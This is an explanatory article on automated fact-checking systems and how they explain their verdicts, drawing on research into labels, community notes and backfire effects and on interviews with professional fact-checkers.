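# Explaining automated fact-checks: what context readers need and what research has shown

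## What does an automated fact-checker do, and what counts as explaining its verdict?

An automated fact-checker is software that judges whether a claim is true. It finds or receives evidence about the claim and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Journalists do the same work by hand at organisations such as Snopes in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, and one check can take them hours or days. Research on automating the job grew after 2014, when Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed splitting it into a sequence of language-processing tasks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now carry out most of those tasks. Many systems also explain the verdict with highlighted text, a written justification or a record of the steps that led to it.

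### From claim to verdict

The standard automated fact-checking process is to detect a claim worth checking, retrieve evidence, predict a verdict, and justify that verdict (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, 2021).

A claim about wind power illustrates this sequence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used it in an experiment at the University of Copenhagen on how people treat AI fact-checks. The claim is that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without repaying the energy used to build it. It comes from a meme that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact dates back to 2015. The meme attributes the words to the Canadian author Thomas Homer-Dixon, but Homer-Dixon explains in *No . . . I did not say wind energy is ‘Idiot Power’* that they come from a chapter by the earth scientist David Hughes, in a 2009 book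 that Homer-Dixon co-edited. The meme omits the middle of the passage, where Hughes says that a windmill at a good site could repay the energy "in three years or less", while one at a poor site might never do so. The line about spinning until it falls apart describes the windmill at a poor site.

Claim detection turns a stream of posts or a debate transcript into a shortlist of claims to check. A common test is whether the public would want to know if a claim is true, as they would for a figure on COVID-19 cases but not for "water is wet". Another is whether anyone could collect evidence about the claim, which rules out opinions and remarks like "I woke up at 7 am today". The system in *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats* (2026) caught 89% of the check-worthy claims in its test (its recall), but only 64% of the claims it flagged were check-worthy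 (its precision). It is sensible to err towards flagging too much, because a person can discard a false alarm but will never see a claim that the software missed. The Copenhagen team skipped this stage and used claims that professional fact-checkers had already chosen.

Evidence retrieval takes the claim, or search queries derived from it, and returns a set of passages, tables or images. Some search methods match words, others compare numerical representations of meaning, and many systems combine the two. The set has to be small. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which the model that gives the verdict reads at most eight passages. The paper illustrates the difficulty of retrieval with an invented claim, that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes one passage naming the founder, another naming her birthplace,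 and a third placing that town in France. "France" is the only content word the third passage shares with the claim.

For the windmill claim, the evidence was two short passages. One came from the PolitiFact article about the meme and mentioned the three-year payback at a good site. The other was a sentence from Science Feedback's *Meme image falsely claims wind turbines produce less energy*, which opens with the words "Factually Inaccurate". Both sources were finished fact-checks, so the system was using verdicts that people had already reached. A claim that began to circulate this morning has no finished fact-checks to use as evidence.

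Verdict prediction takes the claim and the evidence and returns a label, often with a number. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems check only whether the claim agrees with the source they search, not whether the source is correct. For a claim about whether wind turbines produce more energy than it takes to build them, the Copenhagen system, a mid-sized open model called Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, correctly returned "False" with 31% certainty. Greenberg (2021), in *Actually, wind turbines easily produce more power than it takes to build*, cites several studies that put the energy payback time at a couple of years and one that puts it at about six.

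The 31% certainty score reflects how widely the model spread its probabilities across the possible labels. The model assigns a probability P(y) to each of three labels (true, false, not enough information), and the researchers measured its uncertainty as the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ P(y) log P(y). Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and greatest when all three are equally likely. If "False" was the most likely label, the score can't be its probability, because the most likely of three labels always has a probability of at least a third. A reader who sees "False, 31% certainty" could easily conclude that the claim is probably true, but the calculation doesn't support that conclusion.

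The last stage takes the claim, the evidence and the verdict and produces an explanation. Guo and colleagues consider showing only the evidence a weak form of explanation, because a justification should also show how the evidence bears on the claim and what assumptions connect them.

Language models often produce the label and the explanation in a single reply, and the two can disagree. Pavlíček and colleagues traced one such case, the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model received a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. Its written reasoning gave a sound argument that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field read "supported". A validation rule then found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which still did not match the reasoning.

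Newer systems use an agent, a model that chooses its own next step. It decides what to search for, reads the results and decides whether to search again. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can search the web and two scholarly databases, or run code when checking a claim requires computation. After at most eight rounds, it returns a verdict, a confidence score, a rating of its sources, written reasoning and sometimes references.

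### Three forms of explanation

Highlights mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the model. The usual method, described in Sun's doctoral thesis from the Copenhagen group, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives every word or word fragment an importance score. One way to get the score is to delete the word and measure how much the model's output changes. Fact-checking depends on how phrases in the claim relate to phrases in the evidence. Scores for single words miss much of this, so some methods score pairs of phrases instead. For the windmill claim, one pair joined "invested in building" in the claim to "expended to" in the evidence. The Copenhagen researchers had the model turn such pairs into sentences about what raised or lowered its certainty, and participants read those sentences instead of seeing coloured text.

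A written justification is free text that gives reasons for the verdict. The one for the windmill claim made three points: the meme misrepresents its source, well-placed windmills soon generate as much energy as was used to build them, and the second passage confirms that turbines produce more energy than they require. It reads well but makes the small error of putting PolitiFact's paraphrase of Hughes in quotation marks and calling it "the original quote".

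A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before it answers, which becomes part of the text it uses to produce its label. The Copenhagen study did not include one. For the windmill claim, a model might write that the quoted words concern poor sites, that a windmill on a good site repays the energy used to build it within three years, and that the claim drops this distinction, then end with "refuted". Agents leave a longer record, which can include each search they ran and each page they opened.

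### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Sun distinguishes three qualities that people want from these explanations. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the model's verdict. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable it seems to people. Utility is how much it helps someone do a task, such as spotting a wrong verdict.

The windmill justification is plausible, but readers can't tell from the text whether it is faithful. The model may have based its verdict on the sentence about three years, on the words "Factually Inaccurate" in the other passage, or on its stored knowledge (what it learned in training) of a meme that fact-checkers had debunked years before. The justification would be just as convincing in all three cases. Its opening line introduces "the parts of the evidence with the most impact" on the verdict, but the researchers made sure that every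 justification in the study began with that same line.

A system might plausibly reach a label without using the evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested a range of systems on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. The most accurate was a model given only the wording of the claim. It labelled 62% of claims correctly, probably because certain phrasings in that dataset tend to go with certain labels. A fluent summary of the evidence attached to such a label would be plausible but unfaithful, because the model didn't use that evidence to reach the label.

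A faithful explanation can be hard to believe. In another of the windmill pairs, the claim and the phrase "will 'never generate' the energy invested" were treated as agreeing, which lowered the certainty that the claim was false. But the phrase comes from a headline that begins "No, a professor didn't say", so the pairing looks like a mistake to a human reader. If the model did take the headline that way, the explanation accurately reports the model's mistake. That would be useful to an engineer trying to repair the system, but of little use to a newspaper reader who only wants to know about windmills.

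Utility depends on the task in this way, and plausibility doesn't guarantee it. Another claim in the Copenhagen study was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The system returned "True" with 73% certainty, although its evidence included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags". The written justification left out those words and cited the plastic in most brands and "nearly universal" exposure. It was readable, but it supported a wrong answer and wouldn't help anyone catch the mistake. The certainty explanation for the same verdict pointed to the "not all" sentence and to a brand with no plastic in its bags, which is the evidence a reader would need to reject the verdict.

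An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a justification summarises the evidence correctly, it may lead a reader to the right conclusion about windmills even when the model's label was based on something else. But it would not help that reader judge whether to trust the system on the next claim.

### How capable are current systems?

Much of the testing uses AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave an existing agent, DEFAME, written procedures drawn from the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse. Depending on which of four language models it used, the resulting system, SkillCheck, labelled 69% to 77% of 491 claims correctly, two to five percentage points more than DEFAME alone. These models were well behind the strongest available in late 2026, so an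 agent could probably do better now.

Accuracy also makes the systems look somewhat better than they are. The F1 score for a label combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages it over all the labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. SkillCheck's macro-F1 was only 0.47 to 0.50. AVeriTeC's less common labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", are the difficult ones. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the benchmark's second public competition scored above 0.1 on them. A quotation with its middle cut out, like the windmill meme, is a clear example of cherry-picking.

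Finding the evidence remains a large part of the difficulty. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the passages that systems had retrieved with passages chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. When Pavlíček and colleagues switched from small stores of relevant passages to full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and letting the model search repeatedly did not restore it. Performance also transfers poorly between subjects. The best system on a set of biomedical claims had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on that set and 0.31 on ClimateCheck.

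General-purpose chatbots have done worse than purpose-built systems. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that journalists had already checked. Standard models did poorly, and extra reasoning barely helped. A curated database of evidence did help, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Agents can do much better on some material. The agent in *DeepFact* (2026), which checks claims in long research reports, was right 83% of the time, against 69% for the best earlier agent and 59% for the best conventional pipeline. Support for such claims is often scattered across a document, and a checker that reads only snippets tends to miss it.

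Nearly all these tests use old claims, whose answers have had time to appear on the web. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) studied recent claims in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. Their system, RealTiCheck, searches the web for news about a claim and decides whether the evidence supports it. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks, but this score can't be compared with SkillCheck's because RealTiCheck chooses between two labels and SkillCheck among four. The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers to check 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, over six days, and compared the system's verdicts with theirs.

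The result depends on how much of the evidence must agree before RealTiCheck labels a claim "supported". With the threshold at 75%, precision for that label was 0.88, meaning that professional fact-checkers agreed with about 88 of every 100 "supported" verdicts. With the threshold at 25%, the system labeled more claims "supported", and its F1 for that label was 0.83. F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers agreed unanimously. These are good results for day-old news, but they measure agreement with professionals who sometimes disagreed with each other. They also cover only the "supported" label, so they don't show how reliably the system catches false claims, which is what most people want a fact-checker for.

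*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes leaving an agent to check 82 photographs from X overnight. One picture supposedly showed two future pop stars as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would not go on sale until June 2005. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, calls the results brilliant but says they still need human validation. He picked the examples himself and gives no error rate.

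X shows the public AI-written checks through Community Notes, its programme for attaching corrections and context to posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers add speed and increase the number of notes that raters find helpful. People still decide which of these short written explanations appear. DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that a note goes up only when enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate.

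## Why might a true-or-false label not be enough?

Full Fact explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that it does not rate claims as true or false because a claim is often neither, and is instead "missing vital context". Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, an interview study with ten fact-checking professionals, write that most misinformation is of this mixed kind, which may be too strong. Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, sorted verdicts from the American site FactCheck.org into categories, and about three-quarters came out as false and just over a fifth as misleading. The study left out the BBC and Full Fact, whose sentence-long verdicts did not fit the categories, so the share of mixed cases is probably somewhat higher, but many claims that fact-checkers take up are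 simply false.

A true-or-false label leaves out little when a claim would be false whatever the date, definition or source. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) uses the example of a post promising that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. Facebook makes no such donations, and the post is a version of an old scam.

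Other verdicts depend on something outside the claim's wording. The windmill meme is true if "could" means that a turbine at some site might never generate as much energy as it took to build, but the lines cut from the meme show that it is false about windmills in general. A verdict can also depend on the date. A minister's unemployment figure may be right in March and wrong when the clip circulates again in November. Sources matter too, because two careful people can reach opposite verdicts if they rely on agencies that count crimes differently. Full Fact checks the assumption behind a claim as well as its figures, because accurate figures can support a misleading point.

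Someone who sees only "False" beside the windmill meme cannot tell which of these considerations decided the verdict. They might conclude that every windmill generates as much energy as it took to build, which would also be wrong. Nor can they tell from the label alone whether the system has made a mistake. In the Copenhagen experiment, the mistaken "True" for the claim about tea bags looked like any other "True".

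How much a reader loses by seeing only a label depends on how often the label is wrong. People routinely rely on unexplained results, such as thermometer readings. But the SkillCheck agent got roughly a quarter of its test claims wrong, so readers badly need a way to spot its errors. They would need it much less if a system erred once in a thousand claims.

### Four reasons for showing context

People who ask for context may want it for any of four purposes. Justification gives readers grounds for believing the verdict. Error detection lets them notice when the verdict is wrong. Accountability lets people challenge whoever issued it. Persuasion gets more readers to accept it. These purposes can conflict, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict makes the error harder to catch.

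Justification is the least demanding of the four. Full Fact links its factual statements to sources so that readers need not take its word for them. A Polish fact-checker interviewed by Warren and colleagues objected that opaque AI tools offer no "warrant" for the beliefs people take from them. People learn most of what they know from doctors, teachers and encyclopedias, which seldom give their full reasons, but good ones have training, a reputation and a habit of correcting mistakes. A new automated fact-checker has little of that. Until it has more, readers are entitled to see the grounds for its verdicts, whether or not those grounds change anyone's mind.

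Readers need more context to detect errors, because it has to include anything that counts against the verdict. The written justification for the tea-bag claim left this out. Readers also have to examine the context they are given. An American journalist in the interviews said she would click through to every source an AI tool cited and check that it said what the tool claimed. Ordinary readers may not share this professional habit, and Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow an AI system's wrong predictions.

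Accountability matters even when the verdict is correct. The director of a Polish fact-checking organisation told the interviewers that issuing true-or-false verdicts without explanation "would be censorship", referring to a large company removing posts because a classifier flagged them. The term fits badly when a platform only labels a post, but better when it removes or demotes one, because the person who posted it cannot contest the decision without knowing the grounds. Someone must also read the complaint and have the power to change the verdict. If nobody is responsible for an automated fact-checker's verdicts, adding a fluent paragraph to each one does not make it more accountable. Full Fact invites readers to report errors and marks its corrections.

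Experiments can test whether context persuades better than a label. Some researchers have made the much stronger claim that a label alone does harm.

### Does a bare "false" backfire?

Xing and colleagues (2024) write that simply calling a claim "false" can strengthen people's belief in it. In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about corrections as a reason to study explanations. Both papers cite a 2012 review of psychological research on misinformation. Psychologists call this supposed result the backfire effect. If it were common, a bare label would be worse than no label, and the case for adding context would be nearly settled.

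Correcting a false claim may make it more believable, because a correction usually has to repeat the claim, repetition makes it familiar, and people tend to take familiar claims for true ones. Weeks later, a reader may remember the claim but forget the word "false". The best-known evidence is an unpublished experiment with a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside facts. After half an hour, participants misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) describes this as the only clear demonstration of the effect.

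The flyer gave a fact alongside each myth, so it was closer to an explained correction than to a bare "false". That makes it an odd basis for arguing against labels. Taken at face value, it would also count against written explanations, since they repeat the claim too.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) ran a closer test in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*. They divided 380 people in Britain into five groups. One group read ten vaccine myths, each marked as a myth, with nothing else. Another read the same myths with a fact under each, and a control group read unrelated healthcare advice. The researchers measured beliefs straight afterwards and again a week later. The group that read only the marked myths did not hold stronger false beliefs than the control group at either point.

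The bare marking did not help much either. Straight after reading, the group that saw facts was less worried about vaccine side effects than the control group, and the difference accounted for 3.5% of the variation in answers not explained by the rest of the analysis. The figure for the bare marking was 0.6%, too small to distinguish from chance. A week later the figures were 1.5% and 1.1%, and neither difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made. The advantage of adding facts was therefore clear on the day but mostly gone a week later. Ecker and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have missed small effects.

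A correction might still do harm by introducing people to a falsehood they had never heard. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, using three experiments with 1,156 people in total. In one invented news report, a football chairman says that a player's absence is not due to a failed drug test, although the report has not previously suggested that it was. He gives no other cause, so his correction is similar to a "false" label without an explanation. Such corrections did not increase reliance on the false idea, either immediately or after a week. In the third experiment, however, the researchers chose stories that would make readers doubt the correction, and found mixed evidence of backfiring. This matters because people who distrust fact-checkers are among those it is most important for a label to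 reach.

*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* compared three kinds of correction: repeating the false detail and labelling it false, giving the true detail, and doing both. After a delay, all three left belief lower than for uncorrected headlines, by at least 0.20 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Doing both lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations more than the false label alone.

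The backfire effect also has a political version, in which people defend a belief that matters to them and end up holding it more firmly. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* traces it to an early study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who reported that some corrections increased misperceptions among people whose ideology fit the false claim. Prike and colleagues describe this effect as rare, based on current evidence.

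The claim that bare labels backfire therefore does not hold in general. A bare "false" usually helps a little or has no measurable effect. Sources disagree about how much an explanation adds. According to the literature summary in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, explained corrections work better than simple retractions, and long corrections work better than short ones. But *Does Fact-Checking Really Work?*, a post on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, describes a meta-analysis in which the level of detail made no difference. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* found no best format and concluded that repeating the misconception is not a problem. Papers on explainable fact-checking could drop the backfire claim and still have a reasonable case.

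### Notes compared with warning flags

Social media allows a more direct comparison because platforms have used both short flags and explanatory notes. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans. A control group saw the posts alone. The other three groups each saw one kind of fact-check on every misleading post: a flag attributed to experts, a flag attributed to ordinary users, or a real note from X's Community Notes programme explaining what was wrong. Participants rated how misleading each post was and how much they trusted any fact-check attached to it.

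| Points on a 100-point scale | Expert flag | Community flag | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the fact-check | 59 | 57 | 63 |
| Change in how misleading the misleading posts seemed, against the control group | +7.1 | +6.0 | +9.6 |
| Change in how misleading the other posts seemed, against the control group | −5.2 | −5.1 | −3.2 |
| Overall gain in telling the two apart | +6.1 | +5.5 | +6.4 |

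After statistical adjustment, participants trusted notes 4.8 points more than expert flags. The notes' text seems to explain the difference, since participants trusted flags from other users slightly less than flags from experts. But among participants who said they relied little on fact-checks, the gain was only half a point, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Notes also beat expert flags by 2.5 points in helping people recognise misleading posts. But flags helped more than notes on accurate posts, so the overall gains, 6.4 and 6.1, were not significantly different statistically. When participants saw flags on some posts, they took the lack of a flag on others as a sign that those were accurate, which researchers call the implied truth effect.

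In the experiment, readers could safely assume that a post without a flag was not misleading, because every misleading post carried one. On X, the same assumption would often be wrong. Xing and colleagues report that more than 90% of community notes never become visible, so many misleading posts appear without one. The overall score therefore probably overstates how well flags work.

The experiment may also make notes look more effective than they are, because the researchers used only notes that raters with differing views had already found helpful, and attached them only to misleading posts. It did not test how readers respond to a poor note, or to a well-written note on an accurate post. Those cases are the main concern with an automated fact-checker that gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

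Drolsbach and colleagues ran a second experiment with 675 people, half of whom saw the note alone and half the note under an explicit warning label. Average trust was the same in both groups. The label improved people's ability to tell misleading posts from accurate ones by 1.7 points, perhaps because a note on its own can leave the conclusion unstated. Trump supporters trusted labelled notes 2.5 points more than unlabelled ones, while Biden supporters trusted them 2.6 points less. These effects are small, but they suggest that it is better to give readers both a label and an explanation when possible.

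Later research has concentrated on what makes a note good. In Xing and colleagues' collection of almost 105,000 posts with their notes and ratings, raters most often said a note was helpful because it was clear, supplied important context and addressed the post's claim. Raters choose from a fixed list, so these answers are only a rough guide to why they found a note helpful. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) found that raters prefer notes that link to sources without an evident slant. Notes also affect the people who write the posts, who were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*. None of these studies compares notes with bare flags, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from the explanation and how much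 from a public mark of any kind.

### What labels do well

Critics sometimes underrate labels. Two of the Polish fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* said that people understand a label at once, though one of them added that labels make reality "much simpler than it is". Several participants also knew that some readers will remember only "true" or "false", however long the article is. It is better for the fact-checker to choose that word than to leave those readers to choose it themselves.

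Snopes, which rates every claim it checks, explains in its *Fact Check Ratings* that ratings help readers judge a claim quickly, but admits that a one-word assessment can mislead. It therefore uses more ratings than "true" and "false" and asks readers to look at the exact wording of the claim. FactCheckNI, in Northern Ireland, adds "with considerations" to "accurate" or "inaccurate" when some part of the claim needs attention. Readers can see from this label that there is a complication, but they must open the article to find out what it is.

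A fixed scale also lets people compare verdicts. At PolitiFact, a panel looks at past rulings on similar claims to keep its ratings consistent, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*. In the same article, Lucas Graves, who studies fact-checking, calls the choice of rating "as much an art as a science". Even so, it is much easier to see that PolitiFact gave two similar claims different ratings than to show that a fact-checker applied different standards in two paragraphs about two politicians.

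Researchers rely on labels because they can count how often a system's label matches a journalist's, and no such simple count exists for prose. Warren and colleagues note that people building test collections often exclude fact-checking organisations that don't publish labels. Researchers therefore train and test systems on claims that someone was able to label, and the claims that most need an explanation are the most likely to be left out.

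A label can be biased, but a longer verdict leaves more room to hide bias. The Polish director who objected to unexplained labels also warned that descriptive verdicts can manipulate readers' emotions through the choice of verbs. A minister can "state" a figure, "insist" on it or "admit" it, and each verb implies a judgement that no evidence supports. Readers notice such bias, and raters list opinion, speculation and bias among their most common reasons for calling a community note unhelpful.

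### Verdicts a sentence long

Full Fact and Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organisation, publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can specify what is right in a claim and what is wrong. Full Fact puts the verdict at the top of the article, next to a summary of the claim, followed by the evidence with links.

In this style, a verdict on the windmill meme might read: "This leaves out that a turbine at a good site generates as much energy as it took to build within about three years; only one at a poor site might never do so." It takes a few seconds to read and states the fact the verdict depends on, so a doubtful reader knows what to look up. But it has no single word to remember. The Polish director preferred a sentence that readers would remember as text but that could include a word such as "false" or "manipulation", and Drolsbach's second experiment gives that combination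 some support.

There is little direct evidence for sentence-length verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that this less confrontational approach could make fact-checks more effective, but they cite Full Fact's own account of why it works this way. A sentence also has to leave things out. The one above does not mention Hughes, the 2009 book or any study of payback times, though Full Fact's readers can scroll down to find them. An automated fact-checker that returned only the sentence would give readers a clearer verdict than "False", but they would still have to trust it without seeing the evidence.

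## What do professional fact-checkers need an explanation to show?

Fact-checkers who use an AI tool have to defend the verdict to an editor and then to the public, so they need more from an explanation than a reader who is only interested in the topic. In an early attempt to say what an explanation should offer, the computer scientists Kotonya and Toni (2020) proposed eight criteria in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* and checked ten existing systems against them.

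| Criterion | What it asks of an explanation | Systems that met it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Gives a useful next step, such as a corrected version of the claim | 0 |
| Causal | Comes from a full causal model of how inputs lead to the verdict | 0 |
| Coherent | Fits what the reader already knows, or at least the laws of nature | 3 |
| Context-full | Lets the reader fully understand its context | 10 |
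| Interactive | Lets the reader give the system feedback | 2 |
| Impartial | Keeps bias in the evidence from influencing it | 2 |
| Parsimonious | Gives all the necessary information with little repetition | 7 |
| Chronological | Respects when someone made the claim and what was known then | 0 |

Kotonya and Toni scored generously, asking only whether a system's design addressed a criterion, not how well. All ten systems counted as context-full because they showed the explanation alongside the claim and other inputs, though doing so would not restore the missing middle of the windmill quotation. For coherence, Kotonya and Toni settled for a weaker version of the criterion because a fact-check often has to contradict what a reader believes. They gave two systems credit for it because those systems reason with explicit rules.

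Seven of the criteria come from Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach's general list for machine-learning explanations. Kotonya and Toni added impartiality from research on journalism, and linked the chronology criterion to PolitiFact's practice of judging a statement by the information available at the time. Kotonya and Toni did not ask fact-checkers what they needed. Warren and colleagues object that the list reflects the intuitions of people who build models, and they set out to ask the users.

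### Ten interviews in 2024

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents, with two to twelve years' experience, in June and July 2024. Three worked in Poland, one worked in both Ireland and the United States, and the others were in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India. Recruiting them was hard. The advertisements drew more than 200 spurious responses and 31 genuine ones, during a summer with many elections.

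Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants described how they had checked a recent claim, which tools they used, and what information they would want from an imagined AI assistant at each step. One researcher coded the transcripts line by line, and the team grouped the codes into themes. No new themes appeared after the eighth interview.

| Topic | Themes, with the number of participants who raised each |
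|---|---|
| How fact-checkers reach and explain their own verdicts | Evidence quality (10), deciding verdicts (10), communicating complexity (9), explanations that depend on the verdict (6) |
| Where explanations of AI tools would be useful | Evidence retrieval (8), verdict prediction (8), claim detection (6), communicating fact-checks (4) |
| What those explanations should do | Explain processes (9), allow replication (9), allow verification (9), explain uncertainty (8), be faithful to the model (3) |

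These counts show which needs came up in the interviews, so a low count is weak evidence that few fact-checkers have that need. The researchers adapted their follow-up questions to each person's expertise and pursued themes from earlier interviews. The count for replication is also uncertain, because Warren and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that all ten participants discussed it.

### What they want to know at each stage

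Fact-checkers wanted the least explanation from tools that find claims. A mistake at this stage matters little when several tools monitor the same debate, and most participants were glad of the help. The Nigerian journalist had worked out that Full Fact's debate tool picks out words like "highest" and "lowest" and sentences containing figures. Theories like this helped participants decide when to use a tool. Showing the keywords behind a selection would still be worthwhile, because it could reveal bias in the tool's choice of claims.

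Participants regarded finding evidence as the core of the job and wanted to know more about how the system did it. A useful explanation would list the search terms and the sources checked, and give the reasons for treating each document as relevant and credible. The Polish director said that when he judges a report himself, he asks whether it covers the right period, whether anyone has criticised its method, whether it answers the question, and whether anyone has modified the data. If an explanation gave him only the report's name, he would have to make all these checks himself.

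Fact-checkers also need to know what the system failed to find. When the Ukrainian journalist could not verify a figure herself, she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic. A system that returns "not enough information" could help fact-checkers decide whom to ask by specifying what is missing, such as a count that only one ministry holds. Otherwise they have to repeat the search to find out.

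Eight of the ten fact-checkers wanted to see the sources behind the verdict. Several wanted the exact passage, video frame or stretch of audio that had determined it. A Polish fact-checker who examines suspected deepfakes asked for timestamps and screenshots, partly because she could show them to her own readers.

Participants wanted the process described in terms of their own work. The American journalist recalled a claim-detection tool that explained its method by linking to a 20-page academic paper about deep learning. She would rather have read that the tool had searched someone's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords. Seven participants also wanted to know where a tool came from and what data it was trained on, so they could judge where it was likely to fail. This mattered especially to people who work in languages other than English, and to the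 Nigerian journalist, whose accent AI tools could not recognize.

Percentages alone didn't help much. The Polish director asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish participant said it "would be amazing" if a tool explained that its confidence was only 70% because its data came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers. The number alone would make him more sceptical. But when the Indian fact-checker was only half sure that something was AI-generated, a detector's high score made him more confident. That could easily lead to overreliance because, as participants knew, these detectors make mistakes.

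### Repeating the check

The most prominent theme in the interviews was replicability, meaning that a reader can repeat the check and see whether it leads to the same verdict. One Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to search for. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) verifies that its member organisations follow common standards. These standards, set out in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, require members to describe sources in enough detail for readers to replicate the work, unless that would endanger a source. An early version of the code, in Full Fact's *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles*, has almost the same wording, so the requirement was not a reaction to chatbots.

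To replicate a fact-check, fact-checkers need to know how the system searched for evidence as well as the reasons for its verdict. The reasons connect the evidence it found to the claim, so they can be sound even when the search missed something important. Suppose a system checks the windmill meme and finds only a report on a badly sited turbine that never generated as much energy as it took to build. It could return "supported" with an accurate quotation and a working link, and a reader who followed the link would find nothing wrong. If the system also listed its search terms, the reader might notice that it had looked only for failed wind projects. A broader search would then turn up evidence that turbines at good sites generate that much energy in three years.

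*Transparency in AI usage within fact-checking platforms in Spain* (2024) includes tools, along with methods, funding and sources, in the transparency that fact-checking depends on. Three of Warren's participants preferred open-source tools because readers could run them too. Readers would find it harder to repeat a check made with a language model, because the model may answer the same question differently on another day and the company hosting it may change or withdraw it. Wolfe and Mitra, in *The Implications of Open Generative Models in Human-Centered Data Science Work*, extend the discussion of open models and reproducible research to fact-checking organisations. An organisation can keep a copy of an open model and run it again later, but few readers would do so.

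Readers probably don't need to rerun the model, because they can open the sources, repeat the searches and follow the argument without it producing its verdict again.

A fact-check can be replicable without describing how the fact-checker actually reached the verdict. Participants spoke of instinct and of turning chaotic research into an orderly article. One Polish fact-checker's articles begin with a list of arguments that must lead to the rating, and his team goes back to work if the arguments don't.

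Participants disagreed about whether an AI tool should have the same freedom. Three wanted explanations that were easy to follow even if they did not represent the tool's inner workings. The American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". A clear argument can help a reader even if the model reached its label in some other way, but the journalist is more persuasive about searches, because nobody can repeat a search that never happened. A record of an agent's searches would supply much of what participants asked for in 2024, but the software has to produce it, because a model asked afterwards what it did may invent an answer.

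All this takes space, which conflicts with Kotonya and Toni's criterion of parsimony. Warren and colleagues conclude that a system should include the details needed for replication even if they make the explanation longer. They find some support for several of the other criteria, including impartiality. They also count the demand for logical reasoning as support for "causal" explanations, but Kotonya and Toni meant a formal causal model.

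### False, misleading and unverifiable claims

Six participants said the explanation they write depends on the verdict. For a false claim, they explain why it is false and how it arose, such as through misquotation or invention, and then state what is true.

Misleading claims take longer because they are partly accurate. The fact-checker who works in Ireland and the United States summed up the usual message as "this doesn't prove what you think". For the windmill meme, the explanation first has to concede the point about poor sites.

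Participants handled unverifiable claims differently. Three had abandoned some claims because they could not find enough information. Others publish what they have, because it is useful to know that a commonly repeated claim has no good data behind it. In that case, the explanation has to cover mainly where the fact-checker looked, what they found, and what evidence would settle the matter.

Automated systems tend to give the same kind of explanation whatever the verdict. Kotonya and Toni pointed out that unverifiable claims are especially hard for these systems to explain, because a system usually builds its explanation from the evidence it received and can't draw on what is missing.

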